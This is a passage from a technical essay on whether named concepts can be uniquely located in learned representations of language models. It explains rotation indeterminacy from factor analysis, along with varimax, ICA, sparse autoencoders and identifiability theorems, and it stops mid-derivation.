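# Can human-labelled concepts be uniquely located in learned representations?

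## Concepts, factors and the rotation problem

A concept-based audit describes an AI model's internal state or behaviour in terms of properties that people have named, such as past tense, positive sentiment or a request for something harmful. It assumes that each named property has a definite place among the numbers the model computes. Psychologists met a version of this assumption about a century ago, when they tried to describe people's results on many mental tests using a few underlying abilities. They found that many different sets of abilities fit the same table of correlations equally well. Researchers disagree about how far this problem applies to the named concepts in an audit. The disagreement starts from elementary algebra that psychology and machine learning share.

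### Representations, probes and dictionaries

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, and this list is the input's representation at that layer. The list often has several hundred or several thousand entries, and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the entries, and much of the research on interpreting networks consists of looking for directions that match concepts.

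Here, a concept is a property of inputs that a person can name and label. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines it more strictly as an unobserved variable with a limited number of values, each an attribute that people can interpret, such as tense, plurality or sentiment. The paper assumes that many such variables together generate a text. It shows that, under this assumption, a model trained to predict the next word learns representations that approximate a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts' values given the text. Psychologists modelled mental tests in much the same way, with people in place of sentences.

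The simplest tool for finding a concept is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict human labels from a model's representations of the labelled inputs. Training the probe does not change the model. A linear probe gives one direction *w*, and the score of a new input with representation *h* is the weighted sum *h·w*. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes *w* as the direction that best separates the concept from its absence, and notes that researchers then read the score as the strength of the concept at the probed layer. Researchers first used probes to look for parts of speech and verb tense. More recently, according to *What are They Thinking?* (2026), they have looked for time, space and truth.

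A range of directions can predict a label well, and a direction that does so may track something related to the label instead. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), researchers fitted probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to later versions of the same models. The relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees in the later versions, but the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

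Probes need labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them: it is a small network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few directions out of a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. Its first half computes a long list of non-negative numbers, *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Its second half adds up the dictionary directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises

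‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the entries of *f*, is small when most of them are zero, and λ sets how much error the researcher will accept in return for fewer active directions. A feature is one dictionary direction with its activation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained dictionaries 8 and 32 times as large as the representation. The procedure doesn't refer to concepts, and people name the features afterwards by inspecting what each one responds to. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes this process for image models, where users look at representative pictures and highlighted regions and then name each feature.

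An audit can draw on both labels and discovery. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, has the two built in. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) counts about 33,000 "known" concepts, which the company tied to labels during training, about 100,000 "discovered" ones that the model formed without labels, and a remainder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the equation, here with *r* for the remainder:

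*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

The named part *k* is the sum of the known concepts' directions, each multiplied by its activation. The discovered part *u* is the same kind of sum over the discovered concepts, some of which people can name on inspection, and *r* is whatever remains. Because the model's last step is linear, its score for every candidate next word splits exactly into three parts, one each from *k*, *u* and *r*. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies this to harmful outputs, such as instructions for an explosive device. It lists the concepts that drove the output, traces them to training documents, and then suppresses those concepts.

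The three parts add up exactly because the remainder is *defined* as *h* − *k* − *u*. This would hold for any choice of concept directions, even with a quite different vocabulary, so the exact sum doesn't show that the directions are good. Guide Labs similarly argues that, for methods that analyse a model after training, the same activations can be split in infinitely many ways, with no independent standard for which split is correct. The company has an interest in this claim because it is promoting an alternative to those methods, but the algebra behind the claim is sound and much older than neural networks.

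### The factor model

Suppose a group of people take *p* tests. Factor analysis posits a smaller number *m* of unobserved factors and writes each person's results as

*x* = Λξ + ε

Here *x* is the list of *p* test results and ξ is the list of the person's *m* factor scores. Λ is a table of loadings, with one row per test and one column per factor; each entry is the weight of that factor in that test. The last term, ε, is the part of each test result that no other test shares. By convention, every test and factor has mean zero and variance one. These unique parts are unrelated to the factors and, in the basic model, to each other.

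Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, points out that the same equation describes a linear autoencoder, or a generative neural network with a single hidden layer, and treats it as a minimal model for studying larger ones. In a learned representation, inputs correspond to people, entries of the representation to tests, and dictionary directions to columns of loadings. The correspondence is imperfect because factor analysis has fewer factors than tests, whereas an SAE usually has many more dictionary directions than the representation has entries, so it depends on sparsity for any answer at all.

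Nobody observes ξ. What the data supply is the table of correlations between tests, Σ, and the model implies

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ holds the correlations among the factors and Ψ the variances of the unique parts. (Multiply *x* by its own transpose and average over people; the cross terms vanish because ξ and ε are unrelated.) If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ drops out and the shared part is just ΛΛᵀ. Now take any rotation *R*, that is, any matrix with *RR*ᵀ = *I*, and replace the loadings Λ by Λ*R*:

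(Λ*R*)(Λ*R*)ᵀ = Λ*RR*ᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

Rotation leaves the implied correlations unchanged. The factor scores change from ξ to *R*ᵀξ, and since (Λ*R*)(*R*ᵀξ) = Λξ, the part of each person's test results that the model attributes to the factors also stays the same. Testing more people does not help determine the rotation, because the equality holds for the true correlations as well as for estimates of them. If the factors are normally distributed, as the standard model assumes, no other statistic helps either, because rotating a set of independent standard normal variables produces another such set. If the factors have other distributions, the data can contain further information about the rotation, which some methods use.

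With oblique axes, any invertible *m* × *m* matrix can replace *R*, not just an orthogonal one, provided the factor correlations in Φ change to compensate. Such a matrix has *m*² entries, and setting each factor's variance to 1 imposes *m* restrictions. According to Peeters, the analyst must add the remaining *m*² − *m* restrictions to make the loadings unique, and even then the sign of each column may remain arbitrary.

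### Four tests, three descriptions

For example, suppose two verbal tests correlate 0.64 with each other, two number tests also correlate 0.64 with each other, and each verbal test correlates 0.32 with each number test.

One factor cannot produce these correlations. With a single factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the product of the two within-pair correlations would have to equal the product of two between-pair correlations, but 0.64 × 0.64 is four times 0.32 × 0.32. Two factors can produce them in infinitely many ways. The table gives three, and its last column describes the same imaginary person under each.

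| Description | Loadings of each verbal test | Loadings of each number test | Correlation between factors | The person's factor scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General factor plus contrast | 0.693, 0.4 | 0.693, −0.4 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Two near-separate abilities | 0.773, 0.207 | 0.207, 0.773 | 0 | 1.41, 0 |
| Two oblique abilities | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.37, 0.37 |

In all three descriptions, two tests from the same pair correlate 0.64 and tests from different pairs correlate 0.32. In the first, these correlations are 0.693² + 0.4² and 0.693² − 0.4². In the second, they are 0.773² + 0.207² and 2 × 0.773 × 0.207. In the third, they are 0.8² and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8. Each test's unique variance is also the same in all three, 0.36.

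The same geometric picture can be described with three sets of axes. In the first, the general factor is the horizontal axis and the contrast is the vertical one. The verbal tests all lie at one point, 0.8 from the origin and 30 degrees above the horizontal axis, and the number tests lie at the same distance, 30 degrees below it. If both axes are turned by 45 degrees, each point has one coordinate of 0.773 and one of 0.207. The third set has one axis through each point. These axes are 60 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is the factor correlation, 0.5.

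The person in the last column is also unchanged, and every description predicts scores 1.09 standard deviations above average on the verbal tests and 0.29 above average on the number tests, before adding the parts unique to each test. But a report based on the first description would mention high general ability with a verbal slant, while one based on the second would mention very high verbal ability and average ability with numbers, even though the arithmetic behind both is correct.

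The usual ways of forcing a unique answer return different rows. One convention that Peeters lists for exploratory work requires uncorrelated factors whose columns of loadings are at right angles once the analyst has weighted them by the unique variances. Here that yields the general factor and the contrast. Another sets *m*² − *m* loadings to fixed values, which with two factors means two of them; set one verbal test's loading on the number factor and one number test's loading on the verbal factor to zero, and the oblique abilities come out. (Four tests are strictly too few for a two-factor model. Peeters's conditions ask for more than twice as many tests as factors, since otherwise the unique variances may be open as well. The example holds them at 0.36; longer batteries with the same pattern have the same freedom of rotation.)

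Charles Spearman and L. L. Thurstone read such data differently because they had different aims. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman sought a single ability behind all the tests, for which the column of 0.693s is the natural candidate. Thurstone objected in *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931) that factors common to some tests but not all are frequent, and that Spearman's methods handle them only indirectly. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) he turned to isolating distinct mental abilities. His later criterion of simple structure, under which axes are chosen so that each test loads on few factors, selects the oblique pair. Either reading invites what the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later attacked as reification, the treatment of a mathematical summary as a real thing because it has a name.

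### The same freedom inside a network

A network has a counterpart to this algebra, and Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, fits it into a few lines of code. Let a layer turn the input *x* into a representation *h* = *xW*₁, and let the next layer read it as *y* = *hW*₂. Choose any rotation *Q*. Replace the first weights by *W*₁*Q* and the second by *Q*ᵀ*W*₂. The new representation is *hQ*, a different list of numbers, but the output is

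(*hQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*₂) = *hW*₂ = *y*

for every possible input. No test of the model's behaviour, however thorough, can tell the two networks apart. Han also measured how different the insides look. He took the 896-number representations at the twelfth layer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and rotated them. The squared distance between old and new rose to about 700,000 at a full rotation, while a similarity measure that depends only on how the inputs relate to one another registered no change beyond rounding error.

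When one linear map produces a representation and another reads it, the representation can be rotated and the second map adjusted to compensate, leaving the output exactly the same. This fails across a function that acts on each entry separately because, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, a rotation mixes the entries, so rotating before applying the function gives a different result from rotating afterwards.

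In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer reads from and writes to one running vector. *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating this vector therefore requires the input embeddings, every layer and the final output step to share the same rotation *R*. The normalisation step between layers must also commute with the rotation, meaning that the order in which the two are applied doesn't matter. RMSNorm, a common variant that rescales a vector by its overall size, meets this condition once its learned scale factors are moved into neighbouring weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite the older LayerNorm in terms of RMSNorm.

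In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a 200-million-parameter transformer. The model's test loss was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it by far less than a different random start to training would have. They also found that the coordinates training produces are not random. A few carry unusually large values, which they tentatively attribute to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that adjusts each weight separately.

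Concepts can still have locations in a network after such a rotation, because their directions rotate with everything else. If a probe with direction *w* finds past tense in the original model, then *Q*ᵀ*w* finds it in the rotated one, with the same score for every input, since (*hQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*w*) = *hw*. But the rotation does mean that the model's behaviour can't justify giving the 212th entry of the vector a meaning of its own. An audit must get its directions from labels, sparsity or the details of the computation instead. The auditor then faces the same choice that the four tests presented, but for a cloud of points in many more dimensions.

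### Grades of uniqueness

"Unique" can mean several things, and much of the argument about concepts comes from switching between these meanings. A factor or direction is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to a specified ambiguity, which may be large or small.

At the weakest grade, the data determine only a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of some directions. In the example, this is the plane in which the four tests lie once their unique parts are removed. This locates the shared variation but gives no reason to prefer any particular axes within the plane.

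Uniqueness up to a linear map means that some fixed matrix converts one representation into another representation of the same inputs. If a linear probe can read a property from the first, another linear probe can read it from the second. The choice of axes is still open. If the matrix is a rotation, distances and angles also agree, so inputs that are similar in one representation are equally similar in the other. The first two descriptions of the four tests are related by a rotation, while the oblique description is related to them only by a more general linear map.

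The strictest grade in ordinary use is uniqueness up to order, sign and scale, which means the axes are fixed except for which comes first, which end is positive and what units they use. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) regard order and sign as generally impossible to resolve, but harmless. For example, nothing determines whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. An auditor who attaches a name to a single direction needs this grade of uniqueness, but a weaker grade is enough to claim only that a concept is linearly readable somewhere in a layer.

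Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of identifiability that people often confuse. *Statistical* identifiability means that independent training runs produce the same representation, up to one of the ambiguities above. *Structural* identifiability means that the representation they produce matches the factors that actually generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but not the reverse. In the example of the four tests, two psychologists who apply the same convention to the same correlations will always find the same general factor, but their agreement is not evidence that the factor exists.

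Nelson and colleagues compared the representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and expressed the average mismatch as a fraction of the representations' spread. The mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of the coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation with rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. As theory predicts, more flexible transformations reduce the mismatch, but it remains noticeable even with the linear map.

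McCann reports a starker contrast for nine runs of the smaller Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one run reconstructed another run's representations worse than guessing their average. After a single fitted rotation aligned the two runs, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. McCann finds that this rotation looks like a random draw from all possible rotations. He also finds that SAEs trained separately on the different runs have closely matching dictionary directions. These two findings are hard to reconcile, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave corresponding directions almost perpendicular. The reconstruction result is firmer evidence because it tests whether a dictionary works on the other model. McCann has not repeated the test on models above ten billion parameters.

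Agreement with a true structure requires much more. Nelson and colleagues prove that a network that reconstructs its inputs perfectly can recover the true factors approximately, up to order and sign. But the factors must be statistically independent and not normally distributed, and both the process that generates data from them and the network's decoder must roughly preserve distances. They concede that this last condition is difficult to test. Their direct checks of the claim use synthetic and staged images, which, unlike ordinary text, come with a list of factors set in advance.

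## The view that sparsity picks out real axes

Correlations do not determine the axes, as the algebra of rotation shows. The data may still determine them, because a set of test results or activations has a shape that correlations do not capture. On one long-standing view, this shape often picks out a particular set of axes, recognisable by their sparsity, meaning that most values along them are close to zero. Thurstone built his method on this idea, and sparse autoencoders depend on it today. If the idea is sound, a concept can have its own direction in a representation, fixed up to order, sign and scale, and an auditor can name that direction.

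### Simple structure

Thurstone started from the claim that a mental task draws on some abilities but not others. Sharp eyesight, for example, doesn't help someone tell two musical notes apart. If he was right, a table of loadings on the real abilities should contain many zeros. An arbitrary rotation mixes the abilities and replaces the zeros with other values, so an analyst who finds axes with many zeros probably didn't find them by luck.

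In a 1947 book Thurstone turned this into five criteria, which Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote in full. For *m* factors, and reading "zero" as "near zero" in practice, they are roughly these:

1. Every test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Every factor has a set of about *m* tests that do not load on it.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests load on one and not on the other.
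4. For every pair, if there are four or more factors, a large share of the tests load on neither.
5. For every pair, only a few tests load on both.

A plot of the loadings on any two such factors has most of its points near the origin or along two lines, which Thurstone called radial streaks. He trusted these plots more than any numerical check. He wrote that a round cloud of points "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". He thought the five criteria were probably enough to make the axes unique, but he had no proof.

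The second criterion rules out Spearman's general factor before anyone looks at the data, because a general factor loads on every test. Someone who believes in general intelligence therefore has little reason to accept the criteria, even when a set of tests satisfies them well.

### Varimax

Thurstone rotated his axes by hand and judged them by eye. In 1958 the psychologist Henry Kaiser replaced the eye with a formula. His method, varimax, keeps the axes at right angles and chooses the rotation that maximises

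*V* = Σₗ [ (1/*p*) Σⱼ λⱼₗ⁴ − ( (1/*p*) Σⱼ λⱼₗ² )² ]

where λⱼₗ is the loading of test *j* on factor *l* and *p* is the number of tests. The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a factor has some big loadings and many small ones.

In the four-test example, the general factor has a squared loading of 0.48 on every test and the contrast has 0.16 on every test. Neither column varies, so *V* is 0. With two near-separate abilities, the squared loadings in each column are 0.597 for one pair of tests and 0.043 for the other. Each column has a variance of 0.077, so *V* is 0.154. Turning the axes by an angle θ from the general factor gives *V* = 0.154 sin²2θ, which peaks at 45 degrees. Varimax therefore picks the near-separate abilities, uniquely up to order and sign.

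Varimax leaves small loadings of 0.207 here instead of true zeros because it keeps its axes at right angles, while the two abilities that give exact zeros have a correlation of 0.5. If those correlated abilities are the true ones, each varimax axis is 15 degrees off.

A bigger problem is that any factor on which all tests load equally scores zero under the formula, whether or not it is real. Varimax also returns a set of axes for every table of loadings, even a meaningless one. The preference for 0.154 over 0 follows from Kaiser's definition, so a defender of the method needs a further argument connecting the maximum of *V* to the process that produced the data.

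### How heavy tails reveal the axes

Rohe and Zeng supply such an argument by applying varimax to scores as well as loadings. Thurstone wanted each test to involve few abilities, which makes the loadings sparse. Sparse scores mean that each person, or each input to a model, has few active factors, which is also the assumption behind an SAE.

Two independent normal scores with variance one keep the same distribution under any rotation, because their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, so the original axes can't be identified from it. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, the normal is the only distribution of independent variables with this symmetry.

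Now suppose each score is zero for 90% of inputs and otherwise takes one of two values, *s* or −*s*. If the scores are independent, 81% of inputs are at the origin, 18% are on one of the two axes, and 1% are off both. The points form a cross with a few strays, so the axes are easy to see.

Kurtosis puts a number on the difference. For a variable with mean zero and variance one, it is the average fourth power: 3 for a normal variable, and 10 for the sparse one above. If independent scores share the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power along a direction *a* of length one is

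3 + (κ − 3) Σⱼ *a*ⱼ⁴

The sum Σⱼ *a*ⱼ⁴ equals 1 when *a* lies along an axis and is smaller everywhere else. The sparse cloud therefore gives 10 along an axis and 6.5 halfway between two axes, while a normal cloud gives 3 in every direction. When scores are uncorrelated and have variance one, the second term of *V* does not change with rotation, so varimax maximizes the sum of the scores' fourth powers.

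Rohe and Zeng's identification theorem assumes that inputs are independent draws, that the factor scores of each input are independent of one another with variance one, and that every factor has kurtosis above 3. Under these assumptions, the rotations that maximise the expected value of *V* are the true one and versions of it with the factors reordered or their signs flipped. A further theorem extends this result to estimates from large, noisy tables. They also prove that any variable that is zero with probability above 5/6, but not always zero, has kurtosis above 3. Thurstone was therefore in effect checking the condition that makes the rotation identifiable when he inspected his plots for zeros and streaks.

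They illustrate the theorem with a table recording which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the eight leading principal components (the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance) show clear streaks at odd angles, and varimax rotates them to line up with the axes.

The same reasoning could in principle settle the disagreement between Spearman and Thurstone. If general ability and the verbal–number contrast had independent, heavy-tailed scores, the streaks would lie along those two axes, and varimax applied to the scores would find them. If the scores are close to normal, the data contain almost no information about which axes to choose.

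Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that varimax needs the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of factors, and that slightly faster growth is enough. With fewer inputs, varimax can point an axis at a single input, whose fourth power along that axis is then large enough to outweigh the real pattern. For 4,096 factors, the square is about 17 million, which must be multiplied by an unknown constant. That is feasible for a language model, because researchers can run as much text through it as they need. The sample size that Han and Zhang can show to be sufficient rises steeply as the kurtosis approaches 3.

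In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied varimax to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. To test whether the space has preferred directions, they gave each image's vector its own random rotation, which preserves its length but scrambles its direction, and compared the best achievable *V* before and after. Photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, scored far outside the range of the scrambled copies, but images of pure noise did not (p = 0.81). Zhao and colleagues also proved a version of the identification theorem that lets factors differ in variance. Removing misleading background concepts that their method had found raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy in a standard dataset by 22.6%.

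The scrambling test shows that the cloud isn't round, but the identification theorem also requires the cloud to have independent factors. The test doesn't show this, since a simple mixture of two normal clusters would also fail the test for roundness, as Zhao and colleagues note in one of their examples.

### A bias that more data cannot remove

Even where simple structure holds exactly, varimax can miss it slightly. In one example, five tests measure two uncorrelated abilities, verbal and numerical. Two verbal tests load 0.8 on the verbal ability and zero on the numerical one, and two number tests do the reverse. The fifth test, of arithmetic word problems, loads 0.7 on the verbal ability and 0.3 on the numerical one. The true axes give four loadings of exactly zero. Varimax rotates these axes by about 2.3 degrees, moving the verbal axis towards the fifth test, and the zeros become 0.033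 or −0.033.

The reason is that squares and fourth powers are flat at zero. Moving a loading slightly away from zero barely worsens the criterion, while turning an axis towards the mixed test improves it immediately. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this affects every rotation criterion that is smooth and flat at zero, which covers most of the traditional ones. The error depends on the true loadings and would persist with unlimited data, so an analyst can't estimate it and subtract it. Under Rohe and Zeng's assumptions it does shrink as the number of tests grows, but at the rate they established, halving it takes sixteen times as many tests.

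A bias of two degrees hardly matters for naming the factors. But it can be as large as the sampling error, which makes the usual confidence intervals for a loading, and tests of whether it is zero, invalid.

Cui and colleagues offer a replacement whose penalty has a sharp corner at zero and is flat for large loadings. Moving a loading away from zero now raises the penalty immediately, and the mixed test no longer shifts the axes. They also state when the axes are unique among all invertible changes of axes, including oblique ones. Every factor needs some pure tests, which load on it alone, and these must outnumber the tests that point in or near any single mixed direction. The guarantee is local, so the search has to start close to the right answer, and they provide a procedure for finding a starting point.

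The original four-test example has two pure tests per ability and no mixed ones, so this condition selects the oblique pair. But it would select the same pair if a general factor and a contrast had produced the results, because the correlations would be the same. Using the condition to identify the axes therefore requires already accepting that pure tests exist.

### Independent component analysis

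Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on independence and does not require zeros. It first whitens the data, rescaling it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces any linear ambiguity to a rotation. It then rotates the axes until the scores along them are as far from normal as possible, as measured by kurtosis or a similar statistic. This works because a mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. Varimax applied to scores is a closely related method.

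Nelson and colleagues use ICA to reduce the linear ambiguity between separately trained models. They prove that if two representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, applying ICA to each makes them agree up to the order and sign of their components, with an error of at most *K*ε + *K*′ε². The constants depend on how evenly the variance is spread and on the measure of non-normality.

In trained models, ICA achieves only part of this. For the two copies of Pythia-160M, it lowered the mismatch to 0.202, closing 25% of the gap between the best reordering and the best rotation fitted using both models. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, it closed 59% of the gap. This is a demanding test, because ICA processes each model without information about the other. Still, if independence and non-normality fixed the axes firmly, one would expect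 a better result for the language model.

Evidence from biology is more encouraging. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, and trained classifiers to detect whether an experimenter had edited a particular gene. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from good axes. On plates not used in training, they scored higher with ICA axes than with a random rotation of the same whitened data for all six genes. For one gene, the scores were 0.749 with ICA and 0.725 with the random rotation, where 0.5 is guessing. Rotating the data neither adds nor removes information, so the gain must come from the axes.

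### Atomic features

ICA finds at most as many axes as the representation has entries. Many interpretability researchers suspect that models represent far more concepts than that, with only a few active at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make this suspicion into a postulate. For every input *x*,

*f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the representation, a list of *d* numbers. The matrix *A* holds *M* fixed directions of length one, with *M* greater than *d*, and *z*(*x*) is a list of *M* scores, none negative and at most *K* above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed γ > 0,

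‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖

for every *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries. This is the lower half of what statisticians call the restricted isometry property. The number 2*K* appears because two lists of scores with *K* active entries each can differ in up to 2*K* places. The condition prevents such a difference from cancelling out, so two different lists never give the same representation.

Their uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, which they call richness. Every set of *K* features must occur together on some inputs, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Then any dictionary with the same *M* and *K* that reproduces every representation exactly is the same dictionary in a different order. No exact dictionary can manage with fewer than *K* active features per input, and one with fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K*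 of them for some input. (A dictionary with *more* than *M* directions can be different without any such cost.)

A proof that atoms would be unique if they existed is no evidence that they exist. SAEs seem to suggest otherwise, since the features they learn change with the size of the dictionary and the random seed. Peng and colleagues respond with what they call the recovery principle. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the *m*-th most common. A dictionary of size *m* that uses the right *K*, and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every atom with

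*p*ᵢ ≥ *C T*(*m*)

where *C* depends on neither *m* nor *M*. The principle assumes, among other things, that no atom always appears in the company of another. On this account a small dictionary finds the commonest atoms and a larger one adds rarer ones, so dictionaries of different sizes can differ a great deal and still all be partly right. The guarantee itself is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of *m*, though in simulations the dictionaries recovered far more.

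The principle leads to three predictions. Directions in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. When a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows (feature splitting), the broad one should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold all the features.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors for search, a Gemini model from Google and a Nemotron model from Nvidia. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on about 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Two random directions are very unlikely to match by this standard, because in a space of several thousand dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular.

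| Dictionary size | Matched with a second random seed, Gemini | Matched in every larger dictionary, Gemini | Matched in every larger dictionary, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096 reappear in all five larger ones, the best result of the three sizes. At 32,768, fewer than half reappear, even though there are only two larger dictionaries to match. Agreement between seeds also falls with size. The theory can accommodate this because large dictionaries contain many rare features, and at the larger sizes the more common features were much more likely to persist. Raising the number of active features allowed per input from 32 to 128 also lowered persistence, from 72.6% to 58.7% in the Gemini dictionary of size 4,096.

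On the second prediction, dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components from the same collections shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Some of the collections overlap, which helps both methods. The contrast is a success for sparsity, but principal components are a weak baseline. They are ordered by variance, and a small change in the data can rotate components with similar variances into one another. Nobody in Thurstone's tradition would have expected them to be stable. A comparison with varimax or ICA axes would better test whether the sparse dictionaries have found something special.

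For the third prediction, Peng and colleagues looked for features that match known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Average recovery at every level was best in the two largest dictionaries. For the letter *a*, one feature in the 512 dictionary responds to at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with *ah*, *ab*, *ap* and *as*. In the 2,048 dictionary, the best feature for *a* responds to all of the *ah* words but only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups, because narrower features have taken over. In the largest dictionary, one feature again responds to at least 93% of the words in every group. However, the dip disappears if the smaller dictionaries are allowed as many active features per input as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mostly from too strict a limit on active features, and less from dictionary size.

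All three results support the theory, because researchers usually thought that SAE features were unstable and only got narrower. They are weaker evidence for atoms, because any method that picks up common, distinctive patterns in text would show some persistence and overlap. Matches between different models are harder to explain away, but the match rates are lower. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 features, or roughly 8% of each dictionary, have a counterpart in the other whose activations correlate with theirs at 0.7 or more. These include one for trade tariffs and one for mechanical bearings.

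### Where real dictionaries break the conditions

Statisticians have studied the equation *f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*) for decades as dictionary learning, and they have theorems about when its solution is unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) lists three traits of SAEs that keep these theorems from applying.

An ordinary SAE allows only positive activations, so to represent both a property and its opposite, it has to learn two directions that point in nearly opposite ways. This uses up space in the dictionary and violates the requirement that directions be distinct. Training also does not force the dictionary to satisfy restricted isometry, and checking it for every combination of directions is computationally infeasible. Finally, the encoder, the half of the SAE that decides which features are active, works in a single, almost linear step, whereas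 finding the best sparse combination is a hard problem that usually takes repeated correction. Because restricted isometry is not enforced and the encoder makes only one pass, a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable scores for a given input.

Nelson and colleagues propose a remedy for each of these problems. They allow negative activations, add a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards restricted isometry on the combinations that occur, and give the encoder five steps instead of one. They prove that two such SAEs have nearly the same directions and scores, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct their inputs well and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. While preparing a computer-checked version of the proof, they found that their original variety condition was too weak and replaced it.

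The remedies work almost perfectly on synthetic data with randomly generated directions, where they raise the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two training runs from 0.606, for an ordinary SAE, to 0.999. On the activations of Pythia-160M, they lower it slightly, from 0.813 to 0.797. Allowing negative activations, with no other change, gives the highest similarity there, 0.873. The pattern is similar for DINOv2, an image model.

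The theorem requires good reconstruction, which helps to explain the gap. On synthetic data the full version has an error of 0.001. On Pythia, with representations scaled to length one, the error is 0.148, so the dictionary misses around 15% of the squared length. Nelson and colleagues suspect that difficulties in training are the main obstacle, and add that their dictionaries of 4,096 directions may be too small. Under either explanation, better SAEs might still converge on a single set of axes. They might also do so under a third explanation, less favourable to the view, that Pythia's activations are not exact sparse combinations of any set of directions.

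Greater stability also did little to improve the match with human concepts. When tested on how well a few features predict labels that people chose beforehand, the four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909, with the ordinary SAE slightly ahead.

### Do real representations meet the assumptions?

There is good evidence for heavy tails, since the news articles and the CLIP embeddings both have streaks, and a round normal cloud describes both poorly. But the evidence is against independence. In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a broader and a narrower feature, such as "Food" and "Potatoes", in which the broader one was active on at least 70% of the texts that activated the narrower one. Features that overlap this much are far from the independent factors of the varimax theorem.

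Richness fails for a related reason. It requires every combination of *K* features to occur, but if every text about potatoes is also about food, no text has the potato feature without the food feature, so many combinations never occur. The number of combinations, about 10⁴³⁹ with 131,072 features and *K* = 128, is not itself a problem, because there are even more possible texts.

Peng and colleagues show what then goes wrong. Let *a*₁ be the direction for food, *a*₂ the direction for potatoes, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ their scores. For any λ ≥ 0,

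*z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ = (*z*₁ + λ*z*₂)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*a*₂ − λ*a*₁)

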